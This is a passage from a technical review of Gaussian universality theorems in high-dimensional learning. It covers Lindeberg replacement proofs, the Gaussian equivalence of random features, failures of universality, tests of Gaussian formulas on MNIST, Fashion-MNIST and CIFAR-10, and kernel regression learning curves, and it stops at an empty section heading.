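The central limit theorem applies to weights chosen independently of x, but trained weights depend on the training inputs. Saeed and Montanari point out that the projections of the training inputs on the trained weights are generally far from normal, even when the inputs are Gaussian. Under absolute loss, for example, the fit passes exactly through some of the training labels, so the distribution of training errors has a spike at zero.

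Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, avoid this problem with a method that Lindeberg introduced in the 1920s to prove the central limit theorem. They start from the minimum training loss on the original examples, then replace the examples with Gaussian ones, one at a time, until all n are Gaussian. They must then show that the replacements hardly change the minimum.

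To compare the minimum before and after the k-th replacement, they leave out example k and fit the other n − 1. The resulting weights don't depend on example k in either version. The projection u of that example on these weights is therefore close to normal in both versions, with nearly the same mean and variance. Putting the example back raises the minimum total loss by approximately

min over z of [ℓ(z, y) + (u − z)²/(2γ)].

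Here z is the new prediction on the example and ℓ(z, y) is its loss. The second term measures how much worse the rest of the fit gets when the prediction moves from u to z, and it shrinks as γ grows. For the loss ½(z − y)², the minimum is (u − y)²/(2(1 + γ)). If u = 3, y = 1 and γ = 1, the prediction moves from 3 to 2 and the total loss rises by 1. It would rise by 2 if the weights stayed fixed.

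Since u has nearly the same distribution in both versions and γ is nearly constant, the average increase is also nearly the same. For a model with p features, Hu and Lu show that one replacement changes the training error by at most about p^(−3/2), up to logarithmic factors. The number of replacements is proportional to p, so all of them together change the error by at most about 1/√p, which goes to zero as p grows.

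Proving that the test error is universal takes one more step. The proof adds a small multiple s of the test error to the training objective, a term that is not used in actual training. The derivative of the minimum value of this objective with respect to s, at s = 0, is the test error of the trained weights. The replacement argument shows that the minimum is universal for each small s, so the derivative is also universal, provided that the limiting minimum is a differentiable function of s.

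### The Gaussian equivalence theorem

Hu and Lu apply this argument to random-features models with standard Gaussian inputs x. The features σ(fⱼ·x), with fixed random vectors fⱼ, are not Gaussian because the activation function σ is nonlinear. The theorem compares them with the surrogate features

μ₀ + μ₁ fⱼ·x + μ₂ zⱼ,

where the zⱼ are independent standard normals. For a standard normal z, μ₀ is the average of σ(z), μ₁ is the average of zσ(z), and μ₂² is the average of σ(z)² minus μ₀² and μ₁². For the ReLU, the three constants are about 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30.

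According to the theorem, training on the true features gives the same training and test errors as training on the surrogate features in the proportional regime, where p grows in proportion to n and d. The surrogate replaces the nonlinear part of the activation with noise independent of x, so a random-features model in this regime can learn only the linear part of a target.

The proof assumes that the labels depend on a single projection of the input, the loss is smooth and convex, and the penalty is strongly convex (as a ridge penalty is). It also assumes Gaussian vectors fⱼ and an odd activation function with bounded derivatives. The ReLU is not odd, but its simulation results still agreed closely with the surrogate with 200 input dimensions and 600 examples. The inputs x are themselves isotropic Gaussian, so the theorem covers one kind of non-Gaussian feature vector but not photographs.

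*The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020), by Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues, applies the same idea to data that a generative network produces from Gaussian noise. It gives rigorous conditions and convergence rates for one-layer generators, and experimental evidence for deep, pre-trained ones. The paper also derives a closed set of equations for a two-layer network trained online on such data. In online training, each new example is independent of the current weights, so the central limit theorem applies directly and the replacement argument is not needed.

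Saeed and Montanari prove a more general theorem that doesn't assume a particular source for the inputs, only that their projections have tails no heavier than a normal variable's. If all the allowed weight vectors and the teacher's weight vector lie in a domain of Gaussianity, the minimum training loss has the same limit as on the Gaussian surrogate, even if the loss is not convex. In a non-convex problem, a small change in the data can move the best weights a long way, so they track only the minimum loss as they change the data continuously from the original to the surrogate. The theorem covers random features and the features of a two-layer network in lazy training.

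The results for test error need further conditions. One result applies to convex losses with a strongly convex penalty. Another applies to models with enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, but it concerns only the lowest or highest test error among all nearly exact fits. Gradient descent finds one such fit, whose test error could lie anywhere between the two.

### Classes and larger samples

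These theorems let the label depend on a few projections of the input, whereas in MNIST it depends on the class. If two classes have means m and −m, the projection w·x has two peaks whenever w is well aligned with m, even if each class is exactly Gaussian. Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*, therefore use a mixture as the surrogate, with one Gaussian matched to the mean and covariance of each class. They prove that the errors agree, assuming that w·x is close to normal within each class for all allowed weight vectors w. Pesce and colleagues (2023) showed that a single Gaussian is enough in some cases where the labels are unrelated to the clusters.

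Gaussian equivalence can also fail for isotropic Gaussian inputs when the sample is larger. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) study random features when the numbers of features and examples both grow as d². With that many examples, the model can learn quadratic functions. If the target is h₂(u·x) = ((u·x)² − 1)/√2 for some unit vector u, the trained model's output is a multiple of the target plus nearly normal noise. The target is positive for 32% of inputs, whereas a normal variable with the same mean and variance is positive for 50%.

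The Gaussian formula still gives the right errors if the training and test losses are both quadratic, but it fails if either is not. A quadratic target that depends on many directions about equally causes no problem, because its values are close to normal. For targets that depend on a few directions, Wen and colleagues correct the theory by keeping the non-Gaussian terms from those directions and treating everything else as Gaussian. They prove that this gives the right limiting errors for a large class of targets and losses. MNIST has 60,000 training images, which is about 77d or a tenth of d², so it is unclear whether the limit with sample size proportional to d or the one with sample size proportional to d² describes it better.

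### Three meanings of universality

Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, distinguish three properties that earlier papers had all called universality:

- performance universality, which means that the errors are the same as on the Gaussian surrogate;
- score universality, which means that the score, the projection of a fresh input on the trained weight vector, is normal in the limit;
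- minimiser universality, which means that the trained weight vector is itself approximately Gaussian over repeated draws of the training set.

Saeed and Montanari prove performance universality under a condition that makes the score normal. With squared loss, universality can also hold when the score is not normal. In the replacement argument, putting an example back raises a squared loss by (u − y)²/(2(1 + γ)), and the average of this increase depends only on the means, variances and covariance of u and y. Replacing the example with a Gaussian one that matches these moments therefore leaves the average unchanged, even if the distribution of the score u has two peaks.

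This reasoning requires γ to be nearly the same for every example, which is not the case when the inputs have random amplitudes. El Karoui found in 2018 that the error of ridge-penalised regression on such inputs depends on how the amplitude is distributed. With squared loss, a Gaussian formula therefore remains accurate when the scores are not normal, but not necessarily when the inputs differ greatly in length.

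Minimiser universality is plausible for smooth losses because the gradient is zero at the minimum, which makes the trained weights a sum of many small contributions, one from each example. In *A Central Limit Theorem for Regularized M-Estimators*, Louart (2026) proves that any fixed projection of the trained weights is asymptotically normal if its variance does not become too small. The theorem requires a quadratic penalty and a smooth loss whose curvature stays above a positive constant, which excludes logistic loss. The loss must also be a function of w·x alone, without a separate label.

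### Non-Gaussian factors that carry the label

Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, study a class of data for which one can decide from the distribution itself whether universality holds. An input with label y = ±1 is

x = Σ (y sₖ + eₖ) vₖ,

where the vₖ are fixed vectors and the eₖ are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. A fixed number q of factors are informative, with sₖ > 0, and all the others have sₖ = 0. The vectors of the informative factors are perpendicular to those of the others. For a classifier trained with a smooth convex loss and a ridge penalty, Mai and Liao prove that the score on a fresh input has the limiting form

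y m + ψ₁e₁ + … + ψ_q e_q + σz,

where z is standard normal and the other coefficients are constants. The uninformative factors merge into the normal term σz, whatever their distributions. The noise in each informative factor keeps its own distribution, because the classifier gives these few factors substantial weight. The training and test accuracy therefore match those on the Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances if and only if the noise in the informative factors is normal.

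A single factor with sₖ = 1.5 shows how large the difference can be. If its noise is +1 or −1, the factor equals 2.5 or 0.5 in one class and −0.5 or −2.5 in the other, so its sign always identifies the class. With normal noise of the same variance, the sign is wrong for 6.7% of inputs.

Squared loss cannot take advantage of this difference. Mai and Liao prove that it produces weight vectors with the same limiting distribution on the factor data as on the matching Gaussian mixture, and that no loss outside the squared family does so when the informative noise is non-normal. Earlier work had shown that squared loss is optimal for Gaussian mixtures. But logistic loss was more accurate than squared loss with the best penalty in a simulation with 200 dimensions, 800 examples and ±1 noise in one of two informative factors. The best loss for Gaussian data may therefore be the wrong choice for other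 data.

### The score as a projection plus noise

Yaakoubi and colleagues extend this description of the score beyond factor models. They write the trained weights as their average μ* plus a fluctuation that depends on the training sample. The fluctuation has a variance of order 1/n in any one direction, but there are d directions, so its contribution to the score does not vanish when d is proportional to n. It is spread over many directions and therefore nearly normal. The score on a fresh input is thus approximately

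x·μ* + α*z,

where z is a standard normal variable independent of x, and α* is the size of the fluctuation's contribution. A sum of two independent variables is normal only if both of them are, so the score is normal exactly when x·μ* is.

The paper's main example uses 50 training inputs, each with 30 independent coordinates that have two-peaked distributions. The labels are a linear function of the input plus noise. The loss is (1 − η)(t − y)² + η|t − y| for a prediction t, so η = 0 is squared loss and η = 1 is absolute loss, and the penalty is ‖w‖². At η = 0, the test error equals that on the Gaussian surrogate, even though the score is visibly non-Gaussian. For η > 0, the two errors differ.

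In one special case, every coordinate lies very close to +1 or −1, and the label is the first coordinate plus noise of variance 0.1. With the same sample size, dimension and penalty, the paper's formulas for squared loss give an average weight of 0.43 on the first coordinate and 0 on the others, with α* = 0.23. The scores therefore form two clusters around ±0.43, each with a standard deviation of 0.23. The average squared test error is 0.48, the same as for Gaussian inputs, because the formulas involve only the mean and covariance of x.

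The agreement disappears if one uses the same score to predict the sign of the first coordinate. The two clusters hardly overlap, so the prediction is wrong for about 3% of inputs. For Gaussian inputs, whose first coordinate is often close to zero, it is wrong for about 16%. Whether the two kinds of input give the same error therefore depends on the test error as well as the training loss.

The absolute part of the mixed loss causes the failure for η > 0. The gradient of squared loss is proportional to the prediction error, so its averages involve only means and covariances. The gradient of absolute loss depends only on the sign of the error, and its averages depend on the whole distribution of errors. In the fitted model, these errors include a two-peaked part that comes from the difference between μ* and the teacher's weights.

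### What is proved and what is conjectured

Yaakoubi and colleagues prove that any smooth summary of the trained weights varies by about 1/√n between training sets. The proof covers smooth convex losses, strongly convex penalties and inputs that satisfy a concentration condition. The normal term in the score depends on minimiser universality, which they assume. They know of no counterexample to this assumption when n and d grow in proportion, and Louart's theorem proves part of it.

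Yaakoubi and colleagues derive their equations for μ* and α* from a conjecture and from stability conditions on the solution. For Gaussian inputs, the convex Gaussian min–max theorem allows the whole random data matrix to be replaced with two random vectors without changing the limiting minimum. The conjecture is that this replacement also works for non-Gaussian inputs if one of the two vectors comes from the data's own distribution. The mixed loss with η > 0 violates their smoothness assumptions because it has a kink where the prediction equals the label, so that part of the example is supported only by numerical evidence.

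Two special cases support the equations independently of the conjecture. For ridge regression, random-matrix methods give the same formulas. For factor mixtures, the equations reduce to those Mai and Liao proved by leaving out one example at a time.

The equations also show which projection of the data has to be normal. When a classifier is trained with a ridge penalty λ on two Gaussian classes with means ±m and a shared covariance C, μ* is proportional to (λI + νC)⁻¹m, where ν is a positive constant. If the classes differ equally along two directions whose variances within each class are 9 and 1, and λ is small, the direction with variance 1 gets about nine times the weight of the other. The trained weights can therefore favour directions in which the data vary little, so histograms of an image set's first few principal components may miss the projection that determines the error. Yaakoubi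 and colleagues found that a linear classifier on MNIST had a non-Gaussian score and an error that differed from the surrogate's.

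## Tests of the Gaussian formulas with linear models on image data

Several groups have tested whether images meet the conditions of the universality theorems. They trained linear models on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared the measured errors with Gaussian formulas. Across these studies, the agreement is strongest when the labels are coin flips, weaker when they come from a random teacher, and weakest when they are the true classes.

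Most of these tests first pass the images through a fixed feature map. Below, d is the number of inputs to the linear model, which can differ from the number of pixels, and α = n/d.

### Random labels

Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, gave each image the label +1 or −1 at random and measured the lowest training loss a linear model can reach. There is no test accuracy to predict, because no classifier can beat 50% on fresh coin flips. For the squared loss ½(w·x − y)² and a vanishing ridge penalty, the Gaussian formula is

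minimum training loss = ½(1 − 1/α) when α > 1,

and zero when α ≤ 1. The loss is 0.25 at α = 2 and rises towards 0.5, the loss from predicting zero for every image.

The image data followed this curve closely. The tests used MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 transformed by random features, and Fashion-MNIST transformed by wavelet scattering, a fixed set of filters whose output changes little when the image shifts or rotates slightly.

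This agreement is weak evidence about images, because the formula follows from linear algebra alone and holds for any inputs of full rank, Gaussian or not. Least squares projects the n labels onto the d-dimensional space of predictions the model can make. The labels are independent of that space, so on average the projection captures a fraction d/n of their squared length. This leaves a fraction 1 − d/n, and the formula is half of that.

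The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), provides a stronger test. In 1965 Thomas Cover used a counting argument to show that a linear classifier can typically fit random labels perfectly up to n = 2d, again for almost any inputs. No such argument determines the loss for larger n, but the losses on the three image sets still followed the curve for isotropic Gaussian inputs.

To explain this, Gerace and colleagues model the images as a mixture of Gaussian clusters. About half the labels in each cluster are +1, and the loss doesn't change if the score and the label both switch sign. Moving a cluster's average score away from zero therefore cannot lower the loss, so the cluster centres don't affect the minimum loss. If all the clusters also have the same covariance, the mixture has the same minimum loss as a single Gaussian.

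As the penalty goes to zero, even that covariance drops out of the formula, as it does in least squares with more examples than dimensions. The covariance matters at larger penalties, so Gerace and colleagues used each dataset's measured covariance, and the formula fit at every penalty they tried.

Image classes have different covariances. In greyscale CIFAR-10, cars and trucks have similar correlations between pixels, but aeroplanes have clearly different ones. After random features or wavelet scattering, the correlations look alike for all three classes. On raw pixels, the measured losses deviated slightly from the formula.

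In raw MNIST, 67 pixels are also always blank, so the inputs do not have full rank and at most about 717 of the 784 pixels vary. At n = 1,568, the squared-loss formula with d = 784 therefore gives 0.25, when the true value is at least 0.27.

Gerace and colleagues conclude that for fitting random labels, the isotropic Gaussian assumption is "an excellent model of reality". The result is relevant to worst-case generalisation bounds that rely on random labels. However, those bounds are based on the number of misclassified examples, which is a non-convex loss, and universality is only a conjecture for such losses.

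### Labels from a random teacher

In a random-teacher test the labels depend on the images, so there is a rule to learn and a test error to predict. Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, discard the original labels of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10. They map each image to d = 2,000 random features x, draw a teacher vector θ₀ from N(0, I_d) and use the labels

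y = θ₀·x/√d + noise of variance Δ.

For classification they take the sign of this value. They ran each experiment 30 times, with Δ = 0.3 and Δ = 3.

For squared loss with a vanishing penalty and α > 1, the formulas for isotropic Gaussian inputs are

training error = (α − 1)Δ/α,

test error = αΔ/(α − 1).

With α = 2 and Δ = 0.3, the training set has 4,000 images. The training error is 0.3/2 = 0.15, because the model fits half of the noise in the training labels. The test error is 0.60, with 0.30 from noise in the new labels and 0.30 from errors in the weights. The measured errors followed both formulas on all three image sets.

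The features have unequal variances and form clusters, but unequal variances do not affect the match when the penalty vanishes, just as with random labels. With squared loss and n > d, the teacher does not affect it either, because the errors come from noise alone.

With logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), the teacher matters. A random teacher has a typical overlap of 1/√2,000 ≈ 0.022 with the direction of any cluster centre, so its labels are almost unrelated to the clusters. Pesce and colleagues derive that the centres then have no effect on the training or test error in the limit, provided the loss and the teacher treat positive and negative values symmetrically. If the clusters also share a covariance and the penalty goes to zero, the isotropic formula is correct. Results from logistic regression on the image features also matched this formula.

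The remaining condition is that the clusters share a covariance, and random features seem to bring images close to meeting it. One likely reason is that the linear part of 2,000 features of a 784-pixel image spans at most 784 dimensions, so only the nonlinear part varies in the other 1,216 or more. In the Gaussian equivalence theorem, the nonlinear part acts like noise with the same variance for every input. If something similar holds for images, the features have nearly the same covariance in every class along most directions.

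Pesce and colleagues also tested penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10, using the measured covariance of the features. The Gaussian predictions matched the results of ridge regression on CIFAR-10 features and logistic regression on MNIST features.

The formulas were less accurate without random features. Pesce and colleagues tested ridge regression on greyscale CIFAR-10 with raw pixels, wavelet scattering and a type of random orthogonal projection. In all three, the training error matched the isotropic formula, but the test error clearly deviated from it.

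### Clusters with very different covariances

Least squares can explain the split between training and test error. On a fresh input x, the average squared error is Δ(1 + V), where V = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x and the rows of X are the training inputs. V is large when x points in directions that the training inputs hardly cover. Adding x and its label to the training set moves the fit towards that label and reduces the average squared error on that example to Δ/(1 + V).

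For any full-rank inputs, the average of 1/(1 + V) over the training set is 1 − d/n when each V is calculated from the other examples, so the training error is (α − 1)Δ/α on average. The test error depends on the average of 1 + V, which is close to α/(α − 1) only if V is nearly the same for every input. If V varies, the average is higher, and the isotropic formula underestimates the test error.

Pesce and colleagues construct an extreme case with two clusters. In the larger cluster, which has 80% of the examples, half the coordinates have variance 0.1 and the other half have variance 1.9. In the smaller cluster, these variances are swapped. Solving their equations for α = 2 and Δ = 0.3 gives the following errors.

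| Inputs | V | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cluster | 0.74 | 0.172 | 0.523 |
| Small cluster | 3.85 | 0.062 | 1.456 |
| Both clusters together | – | 0.150 | 0.710 |
| Single Gaussian | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.600 |

The small cluster varies most in directions where the large cluster provides little data, so the model predicts labels badly for new points from the small cluster but closely fits the labels of its training points. The two effects cancel in the training error but not in the test error.

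Pesce and colleagues suggest that unequal class covariances also explain the deviations on CIFAR-10. Differences in contrast between photographs of the same class would have a similar effect, because high-contrast images have a larger V. The experiment does not separate these two causes.

### Teachers correlated with the cluster centres

The Gaussian formulas can also fail when the teacher is correlated with the clusters. Pesce and colleagues analyse ridge regression on two clusters with opposite centres and identity covariance. In simulations with 500 dimensions, α = 1.2 and a penalty of 0.7, they gradually turned the teacher towards the line joining the centres. The training errors of ridge and logistic regression differed from the Gaussian prediction even when the teacher was only slightly correlated with that line.

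Suppose the centres are at distance 2 from the origin, the noise variance is 0.3, and the teacher's output has variance 1 within each cluster. At these values of α and the penalty, ridge regression recovers on average half of each teacher weight in directions of variance 1. For a teacher perpendicular to the line joining the centres, the test error is 0.69, as the isotropic formula predicts. For a teacher along that line, the test error falls to 0.55, because the distance between the clusters raises the total variance in that direction from 1 to 5 and ridge regression recovers five sixths of the weight.

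For ridge regression, this departure arises because the Gaussian prediction uses the covariance within a cluster, which is the identity. A single Gaussian with the pooled covariance, which has variance 5 along the line, also gives 0.55. The formulas for the mixture and for this Gaussian agree at every sample size, penalty and noise level, so with squared loss the two peaks matter only through the variance they add. With logistic loss, the pooled covariance is not enough in general, because the loss also depends on the shape of the score distribution.

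The departure disappears for squared loss when the penalty goes to zero and n exceeds d. Ridge regression then recovers every weight on average, including those along the line between the centres. A successful test in that setting therefore cannot show whether the labels are related to the clusters.

### True labels

The formulas require a teacher vector, which real class labels don't provide. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, treat the dataset as the whole population and find a vector that reproduces all of its labels. They then calculate the errors for Gaussian inputs with the measured covariances. The procedure becomes unreliable when the number of training samples n approaches the size of the dataset, because the training sample is no longer a small part of the population.

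The predicted errors matched the measured ones for ridge regression on MNIST, with odd and even digits as the two classes, but not for logistic regression on CIFAR-10. The formula also failed to predict the fraction of images misclassified by the sign of a least-squares fit, although it correctly predicted the squared error for the same weights.

The squared error depends only on means and covariances, but the fraction of wrong signs also depends on the shape of the score distribution. For example, suppose a class with label +1 contains two digits, equally common, whose scores cluster tightly around 0.1 and 1.1. No image in the class gets a negative score. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives the same squared error, 0.41, but puts about 12% of the scores below zero.

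The success of ridge regression seems to conflict with the correlated-teacher result, since true labels are strongly related to the clusters. One explanation, from Pesce and colleagues, is that when there are many more features than images, many vectors reproduce the labels exactly, and the shortest can be nearly unrelated to the cluster centres. In their two-cluster model with centres at distance 1 from the origin, the gap between the mixture and isotropic formulas is proportional to the square of the teacher's overlap with the centres. Fitting the teacher with one example for every ten dimensions reduces this square to about 3% of its value for the original teacher.

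A simpler explanation is that Loureiro and colleagues use the measured covariance, which includes the variance between classes. In the two-cluster model, using this covariance is enough to make the Gaussian formula correct for squared loss, however strongly the teacher correlates with the cluster centres.

Yaakoubi and colleagues trained a classifier on raw MNIST pixels, with the digits 3 and 6 as one class and 4 and 7 as the other. The histogram of its scores differed clearly from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. Its measured performance differed both from a prediction that assumed normal scores and from the performance of a classifier trained and tested on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the images.

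Their corrected formula, which adds normal noise to the image's projection on the average trained weights, matched both the histogram and the measured performance. But it requires the actual distribution of that projection, which is much more information about the images than their mean and covariance. In this test, each class contains two different digits, which makes a score distribution with several peaks more likely than in a task with one digit per class, so the size of the error may not be typical of MNIST.

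In these studies, the Gaussian formulas were accurate on true labels only for squared loss and squared error. They predicted classification results well only when the labels were random or came from a random teacher, so those results are not a reliable guide to how many digits a linear classifier will misread.

### Features of trained networks

People often train a linear model on the features of a network already trained on images. In *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data ...*, Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020) analyse such features for images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns Gaussian noise into realistic pictures.

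Their argument starts from the fact that a smooth function of many independent normal variables, such as the length of a Gaussian vector, usually stays close to its average. The layers of a GAN and of the network that computes the features stretch distances by at most a limited factor. Smooth functions of the features therefore also usually stay close to their averages, provided that the total stretching does not grow with the size of the network.

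Seddik and colleagues then study the Gram matrix, which contains the inner products between the feature vectors of every pair of images. They prove that when there are many images and many features, the matrix's eigenvalues and leading eigenvectors behave as if the features in each class were Gaussian with that class's actual mean and covariance. Features of images generated by BigGAN, a large GAN, matched this prediction, and simulations with ImageNet photographs gave similar results.

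The surrogate is a mixture with one Gaussian per class, so the theorem does not justify replacing all the features with a single Gaussian. A match in the Gram matrix also does not guarantee the same accuracy for every classifier. In Mai and Liao's factor model, logistic regression can perform differently on two data distributions with the same class means and covariances.

Learning curves also provide direct evidence. Loureiro and colleagues found that the Gaussian formula for ridge regression matched the errors on Fashion-MNIST when the inputs were features from a trained network. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) likewise reports that random-matrix models predict how well real neural representations generalise, and Pesce and colleagues cite it as numerical evidence for Gaussian formulas in ridge regression. These results are closer to practice than tests with random features,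 but they too use squared loss.

Training can also break the equivalence. Pesce and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Ba and others that, in random-features models, Gaussian universality holds after a fixed number of gradient steps on the hidden weights but fails if the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. By contrast, Gerace and colleagues mention a suggestion that deep networks learn features in which the classes form Gaussian clusters with similar covariances. Such features would meet the equal-covariance condition, but the true labels would still be related to the cluster centres.

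### Autoencoders

Autoencoders learn to reproduce their input without labels. A linear autoencoder reconstructs a centred input x as Wx, and its average squared error on fresh data is Tr[(I − W)Σ(I − W)ᵀ], where Σ is the covariance of the data. The error depends on the data only through Σ, so for any fixed W it is the same on images as on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. A match between the two errors is therefore not evidence that the images are nearly Gaussian.

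Nonlinear autoencoders can also have the same error on highly structured data as on Gaussian data. Suppose a network rotates x, keeps only the sign of each rotated coordinate, multiplies the signs by a constant and rotates back. For isotropic Gaussian inputs of variance 1, the lowest error per coordinate is 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36 for every rotation. If the input coordinates are instead independent and equal to +1 or −1, the network can reconstruct them perfectly by leaving them unrotated. But after a typical random rotation, each coordinate is a sum of many small terms and is therefore close to normal. The error is then about 0.36 again, because the network does not use the structure of the data.

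## Predicted and measured learning curves in kernel regression

Kernel methods can fit nonlinear rules. For isotropic inputs, a simple law gives the number of examples they need when the kernel is rotation-invariant, meaning that K(x, x′) depends only on the lengths of x and x′ and on their inner product. Rotation-invariant kernels include the Gaussian kernel and the neural tangent kernel, which describes a very wide dense network in lazy training.

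*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves the law for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, which in high dimension are nearly the same as isotropic Gaussian inputs. If the number of examples n lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), kernel ridge regression learns only the part of the target that a polynomial of degree ℓ can express. No other method that uses such a kernel can do better. As n grows, the error therefore falls in steps, near d, d², d³ and so on.

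The steps come from rotational symmetry. There are about d^ℓ/ℓ! independent polynomials of degree ℓ in d variables, and on isotropic inputs a rotation-invariant kernel gives them all equal weight. It therefore learns them all at once, which takes about as many examples as there are polynomials. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, observed the steps with a Gaussian kernel on standard normal inputs in 20 dimensions. With a small ridge penalty, the error dropped sharply near n = 20, the number of linear terms, and near n = 210, the number of quadratic terms. A larger penalty smoothed out these drops.

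Kernels classify MNIST digits much better than a linear rule does, although the theory for isotropic data predicts hardly any improvement. Under that theory, MNIST's 60,000 training images are enough for a kernel to learn the 784 linear terms but too few for it to learn the 307,720 quadratic ones. On Fashion-MNIST, kernel methods are about as accurate as a two-layer network, and a linear fit is clearly worse than both.

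### Inputs with a few strong directions

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, resolve the conflict by dropping isotropy. In their spiked covariates model, the inputs have variance r² along d₀ signal directions and variance 1 along the remaining d − d₀ noise directions. The label depends only on the signal directions. The law of steps still holds, but with d replaced by the effective dimension

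d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

Suppose d = 784, d₀ = 14 and r² = 56. Then d/r² is also 14, so the effective dimension is 14. Quadratic functions of the signal take about 14² = 196 examples, and functions of degree 4 take about 14⁴ = 38,416, fewer than the 60,000 training images in MNIST. On isotropic inputs, degree 4 would take about 784⁴, or 380 billion. If r² is only 7, the effective dimension is 112, and 60,000 examples are enough for degree 2 but not for degree 3.

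Both terms in the maximum come from the share of the total variance that lies along one signal direction. The larger a direction's share, the more it contributes to the inner product x·x′, and the sooner the kernel learns functions of it. Each signal direction has a share of r²/(d₀r² + d − d₀). The inverse of this share, d₀ + (d − d₀)/r², is never more than twice the effective dimension. In the first example it is 27.75, compared with an effective dimension of 14. The theorem describes growth rates and ignores constant factors, but 27.75⁴ is about 593,000, or 15 times 14⁴, so the figure of 38,416 for 14⁴ is only a rough guide.

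One can apply the model crudely to MNIST. The first 87 principal components hold 90% of the variance, and on average each has about 72 times the variance of one of the other 697. Taking d₀ = 87 and r² = 72 gives an effective dimension of 87. Learning a quadratic function then takes about 7,600 images and a cubic one about 660,000, so a kernel should learn quadratic functions from MNIST but not cubic ones. The 90% cutoff is arbitrary because MNIST's eigenvalues fall gradually, with no gap between signal and noise.

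The effective dimension also determines how many units a random-features model needs. A trained two-layer network is different because its hidden weights can point along the signal directions. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that the lowest error a network of a given width can achieve does not depend on r². The theorem does not show that gradient descent finds such a network, so they also trained networks on simulated data with d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. The networks had much lower test errors than the corresponding kernel. As the signal variance decreased, the kernel's error rose quickly, while the networks' error rose more slowly. The kernel's learning curves for different r² nearly coincided when plotted against log n/log d_eff, as the theorem for kernel regression predicts.

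### Making Fashion-MNIST more isotropic

If kernels succeed on images because a few directions hold most of the variance, they should do worse when the other directions gain variance. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST. They wrote each training and test image as a sum of cosine waves, added Gaussian noise to the high frequencies, and converted the result back to pixels. They did not change the low frequencies, which hold over 95% of the variation between images. The noise carries no information about the label, so a learner that ignored it would lose little accuracy.

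Without noise, a two-layer network with 4,096 hidden units, its lazy version, a random-features model with about as many parameters, and the corresponding kernels reached similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the covariance eigenvalues became more equal, and the accuracy of the kernels and the two fixed-feature models fell rapidly. The network's accuracy also fell but remained much higher than theirs.

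A smaller test used greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cats, with 10,000 training images. The network outperformed its neural tangent kernel by 0.6 percentage points without noise and by 4.5 points when the noise was three times as large as the image.

A second experiment replaced the low frequencies of each image with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance. This kept the covariance of the strong directions but removed their connection to the labels, so only the weaker high frequencies could identify the class. The kernels again deteriorated much faster than the networks, both with dense networks on Fashion-MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Kernels thus need images with most of their variance in a few directions, and labels that depend on those directions. These experiments measure accuracy at a fixed sample size, so they do not test whether the required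 number of images grows as a power of the effective dimension.

### From kernel eigenvalues to a learning curve

Real covariances have no clean division into signal and noise, and predicting the whole learning curve takes a more detailed description of the kernel. Any kernel is a sum

K(x, x′) = Σ λᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x′),

where the eigenfunctions φᵢ are uncorrelated over the input distribution and have mean square 1. They are the principal components of the features that the kernel implicitly computes, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along each. The target is also a sum of eigenfunctions, Σ vᵢφᵢ(x), with coefficients vᵢ.

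Bordelon and colleagues derived the average test error from the λᵢ and vᵢ. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, put the result in a simpler form, with a quantity they call learnability:

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

This is the fraction of the coefficient vᵢ that the fit recovers on average. The threshold κ works as in linear regression with unequal variances, but with kernel eigenvalues: without a ridge penalty, it makes the Lᵢ add up to n. If the labels carry noise of variance ε², the test error on new noisy labels is

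n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²) × [Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + ε²].

For example, suppose a kernel has 100 eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 4, 200 with eigenvalue 1 and 100 with eigenvalue ¼, and is trained on 200 noiseless examples. The threshold is κ = 1, because the learnabilities are then 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and their sum over all eigenfunctions is 80 + 100 + 20 = 200, the number of examples. The prefactor in the error is 200/(200 − 118) ≈ 2.44. A target of variance 1 made of eigenfunctions from the first group has an error of 2.44 × 0.2² ≈ 0.10. A target of the same variance made of eigenfunctions from the last group has an error of 2.44 × 0.8² ≈ 1.56, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting zero.

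Simon and colleagues prove that, for every kernel without a penalty, the learnabilities of any complete set of uncorrelated functions add up to exactly n, the number of training examples. A kernel can therefore raise the learnability of some functions only by lowering that of others. Unlike this sum rule, the error formula is an approximation that treats the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables.

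The approximation works well on MNIST. Bordelon and colleagues treated 8,000 digit images as the entire population and calculated the eigenfunctions numerically from the matrix of kernel values between the images. The predicted error matched the measured error of both kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel of a three-layer network and a trained network. But the calculation needs every image and label in the population, and it does not show which properties of the images matter.

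### Kernel eigenvalues from the covariance

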